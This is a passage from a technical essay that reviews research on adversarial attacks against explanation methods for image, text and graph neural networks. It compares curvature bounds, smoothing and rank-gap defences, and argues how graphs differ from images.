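Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for small changes to a photograph that keep the predicted class but alter the saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance. They used 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. One attack lowered the importance of the pixels that originally scored highest, another moved the map's centre of mass, and a third raised the importance of a chosen region. In one case, the map's focus moved from a truck to a cloud above it, while the network still recognised the truck.

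Even when every pixel value rose or fell by 8 at random, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Chance alone would keep 2% of them there in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. But this noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps, so much of the loss came from high scores moving to nearby pixels. The attacks did far more damage, and integrated gradients was the method they affected least.

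Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can even choose the new map. Their attack adjusts the image to minimise

$$\|h(x_{\text{adv}})-h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{\text{adv}})-g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ the target map and $g$ the network's output. A picture of a dog could then receive the explanation of a picture of a cat. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the output typically moved by about 0.001.

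Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in explanations to the network, not to a fault in the explanation methods. A gradient measures sensitivity at one input, and they write that it does so correctly both before and after the attack, but the network's sensitivities differ sharply between two nearly identical images. The signed edge scores in the rotation example can be defended in the same way, because they changed when the dependence on individual edges changed.

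That defence is weaker for some newer explanations. Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its heatmaps show how well each patch of an image matches a word, but the prediction comes from a separate vector for the whole image. An attacker can therefore try to change the patches while holding that vector steady. On ImageNet, the Jaccard index between the top patches before and after the attack was only 0.45 to 0.55, and the largest change in a class probability was 0.004. On two other datasets, the index was 0.56 to 0.87. But in two of the three versions of CLIP, the whole-image vector turned by about 36 degrees on ImageNet, so the model's internal computation had changed too.

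### How curvature limits the change in a gradient

A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so no attack on the input can change the gradient.

Ghorbani and colleagues say that the simplest vulnerable model applies one nonlinear function to a weighted sum, $S=g(w^\top x)$. Each pixel's score then changes by the proportion

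$$\frac{w^\top\delta\; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large $w^\top\delta$, which helps explain why large images are more fragile. But with a single neuron, this scales every pixel's importance by the same proportion, so the pixels keep their order. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescale each map to a fixed total, which would cancel the change. Reordering the pixels requires at least two neurons that respond to different patterns.

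Dombrowski and colleagues give a geometric bound. All inputs with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the input moves along the surface, the gradient turns as fast as the surface bends. For an original input $p$ and an altered input $p_0$ with the same output,

$$\|h(p)-h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta C\,d_g(p,p_0)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby, $d_g$ is the distance along the surface, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. A step of 0.1 turns the perpendicular by about 6 degrees on a circle of radius 1 and by 57 degrees on a circle of radius 0.1.

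The number $\beta$ is a parameter of softplus, the smooth version of ReLU. A ReLU network's surfaces consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp kinks, where the gradient jumps. Softplus rounds off the kinks, and a smaller $\beta$ rounds them more. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation with softplus and a $\beta$ of about 1, but leave the network that makes the predictions unchanged. This recovered the original maps after an attack. However, the explanation now describes a smoothed copy of the network and may miss sensitivities of the real one.

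Another option is to train the network to have less curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) finds that larger learning rates reduce curvature and make gradient explanations more robust. Using an explicit penalty on curvature took about four times as long. The benefit often doesn't extend to attention weights normalised by softmax. These weights can move further when attention can concentrate more strongly on a few items, and larger learning rates allow more concentration. GATs use the same normalisation, so their attention weights should have the same problem.

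Stability is no better a guide to an explanation's quality on images than on graphs. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), guided backpropagation was more stable than plain gradients on one image network, with an instability of 0.100 against 0.181. But its fidelity was lower, at 0.022 against 0.093, and it is one of the methods whose explanations barely changed when the network's weights were randomized in the original sanity check.

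### Swapping words in a text

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replaced words in film reviews with near-synonyms and kept only the versions whose predicted label stayed the same. The table gives the rank correlation between integrated gradients' word scores before and after the replacements for two language models. A value of 1 means the order did not change.

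| Words replaced | DistilBERT, chosen swaps | DistilBERT, random swaps | RoBERTa, chosen swaps | RoBERTa, random swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Random swaps alone produce much of the change. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. Choosing a different method can therefore change an explanation more than a light attack does, although the tasks differed.

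Some of these predictions also became less confident. After four swaps, DistilBERT's average confidence dropped from 0.97 to 0.82. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. RoBERTa is the more convincing case, because its explanations changed while its average confidence stayed at 0.98.

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, ran a similar attack on five datasets, six architectures and three explanation methods. The attack starts with the words whose removal most alters the explanation and tries up to 15 substitutes for each. In one news story, the correlation between the explanation's old and new scores fell to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

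However, one of the swaps in that story replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", a different person. The attack's most frequent substitutions included "goldman" for "reuters" in news and "wicked" for "bad" in film reviews. Such edits may justify a change in the explanation. Ivankay and colleagues conclude from the unchanged predictions that the explanations are unfaithful, but this assumes that the reasons for an unchanged prediction are also unchanged. Many graph tests have the same weakness.

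Recent papers on language models disagree on whether an explanation should stay the same when a text is reworded. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) treats it as a strength of a method if words keep their ranks when a sentence goes from active to passive. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) accepts that rankings may change under paraphrase if the dependencies between parts of the text change, and also checks whether removing the top-ranked parts affects the model. The second approach seems better because it tests the explanation against the model's behaviour.

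The effect of altering the input also depends on the unit of explanation. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) traces a chatbot's unsafe answers to earlier parts of the conversation. Paraphrasing the user's turns lowered the F1 score from 61.9 to 46.9 for finding the responsible turns, but only from 91.4 to 88.0 for finding shorter passages.

### Why gaps between scores matter

Low curvature limits how far the scores move, but even a tiny movement can reorder two features that are almost tied. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, therefore consider the gap $h(x,i,j)$ between the scores of features $i$ and $j$. They define thickness, $\Theta$, as the average gap along the straight line from the original input to an altered one, and bound it from below:

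$$\Theta \;\ge\; h(x,i,j) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest allowed change to the input, and $H_i$ describes how fast feature $i$'s score changes with the input. (Since the bound uses $H$ only at the original input, it seems to hold only approximately unless $H$ is constant nearby.)

Suppose the gap is 0.02, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the two rates differ by 1. The bound is $0.02-0.05=-0.03$, so it doesn't guarantee that the order holds. Halving the curvature raises the bound to −0.005, which is still negative. Widening the gap to 0.12 raises it to 0.07 without any smoothing. Thickness is an average along the line, and at the far end the gap can shrink by twice as much, or 0.1, but a gap of 0.12 would still be positive there.

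The distance between two maps can therefore be misleading. In an image example from Chen and colleagues, the map closer to the original kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while the map further from it kept 92%.

The R2ET training method widens the gaps between the top features and the rest, and reduces curvature. The next table gives the percentage of the top 50 features that stayed in the top 50 after an attack on the ranking. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain images, and ADHD and BP contain graphs.

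| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.0 | 66.5 | 45.5 | 69.4 |
| Lower curvature only | 85.2 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Wider gaps only | 82.8 | 67.3 | 60.7 | 70.9 |
| Both | 85.7 | 75.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |

The combination helped clearly on ADHD and hardly at all on MNIST. Reducing curvature alone did better than the combination on CIFAR-10 and BP, though on BP the resulting network separated the classes less well than one trained with a variant of R2ET. The argument about gaps is sound, but the table doesn't show that widening them always helps.

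On ADHD with ordinary training, an attack that maximised the distance between the maps left 81.1% of the top features in place, while the attack on the ranking left 45.5%. Both attacks limit the total size of the change to the input numbers, so these results don't show what happens when someone adds or deletes a few edges.

Gaps also explain why the ranking in the four-neighbour example changes only after about 24 degrees of rotation. Message 3 must move by at least 0.8 to overtake message 2, and at that angle it has moved by 0.82.

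### Whether messages make graphs different

Dependence on neighbours' messages doesn't by itself distinguish GNNs from image networks. The four messages, of two numbers each, form a single vector of eight numbers, just as an image's pixels form a vector. The logit is linear in these eight numbers, so its surfaces of constant value are flat. Dombrowski and colleagues' bound therefore allows no change in the feature gradients, and they do stay the same throughout the rotation.

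The edge scores change because the derivative with respect to an edge's mask value contains the message itself, so each score equals gradient × input, summed over the message's entries. Liu and colleagues are therefore right that the geometric analysis doesn't cover their example, but the reason is the choice of score.

The rotation is possible because a sum discards information. If $n$ messages have $d$ entries each, their sum has only $d$ entries, which leaves

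$$nd-d=(n-1)d$$

independent directions in which the messages can change without affecting the sum. One can alter all but one of the messages freely and use the last one to compensate. In the example, this gives six of eight directions. The rotation adds $(1.732,-1)$ to message 3 and subtracts the same vector from message 4, so it stays within those six. The logit ignores a seventh direction, because it doesn't use the second entry of the sum.

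Image classifiers also ignore some directions of change in their input, usually far more than graph neural networks do. A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) and 1,000 classes ignores at least 149,528 directions, or over 99% of its input dimensions.

A linear image classifier can reproduce the rotation example. Suppose four pixels have the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1, and their brightness changes from $(0.5,0.4,0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.4,0.9,0.9)$. The classifier's score is 0.9 both times, and the gradient stays at $(1,1,1,-1)$. But gradient × input changes from $(0.5,0.4,0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.4,0.9,-0.9)$, so the top two pixels by absolute value are now the last two instead of the first two. As on the graph, the new gradient × input values are correct, but ranking them by absolute value is a mistake.

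In graph networks and in those for images and text, an explanation can therefore change because the gradient changes direction, which requires curvature, or because the contributions shift between inputs, which can happen even in a linear model. Learned masks can also change for a third reason. According to *From Graphs to Gradients*, a small change to the input can lead an explainer's optimisation to a different local optimum.

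### What does differ on graphs

People can judge by eye whether two photographs are nearly the same, but they can't do this with graphs. A researcher has to choose a measure of graph similarity, and the choice affects the result. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) scored SubgraphX's stability with two such measures and got different scores, even though the explanations of the original graph were identical. Text lies between images and graphs, because a reader would notice the change from Rumsfeld to Clinton even though the attack's synonym list allowed it.

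The units that explanations score also differ in size. Noise can replace most of the top 1,000 pixels in a saliency map without changing the map's overall shape, because the new top pixels are often close to the old ones. An edge carries a whole message, and an explanation may contain only four or five edges, so replacing one is a large change. Words are more like edges. When Ivankay and colleagues apply integrated gradients, they add up the scores of all the entries in a word's vector, just as an edge score adds up the entries of a message.

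The curvature bound relies on a continuous path between the two images, which exists because pixels can change gradually. Adding an edge or swapping a word is a discrete change, so the bound doesn't apply directly. In a GCN, an added edge can also change the weights of other messages, whereas a swapped word leaves the other words' input vectors unchanged.

Shared weights probably matter most for the choice of explainer. A linear image classifier has a separate weight for each pixel, so its gradient ranks the pixels. A one-layer GNN that adds its messages applies the same weights to all of them, so its feature gradient is the same for every neighbour. Explainers for graphs therefore often use edge scores that include the messages, and these scores can change even when the gradient doesn't.

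Adding up messages also makes some harmless-looking changes predictable. Whatever the trained weights are, the sum stays the same if two neighbours swap messages, or if one message gains a vector that another loses. In a linear image classifier, the ignored directions depend on the weights that training produced. (Convolutional networks that average over all positions in an image have a similar symmetry.)

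This symmetry is harder to exploit in a deeper GNN, because a single message usually can't be set independently of the others. In simple GNNs, a node sends the same vector to all its neighbours. Changing neighbour 3's features to rotate its message to the target would also change its messages to other nodes, and part of that change could reach the target in a later layer and spoil the cancellation.

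It is also harder to trace why an explanation changed when effects travel over several edges. If every node has ten neighbours, up to 910 other nodes can influence a prediction through three layers. Image networks also combine distant pixels, but the viewer can see the whole image. A GNN explanation usually shows only a few nodes, so the reader may not see the change that altered it.
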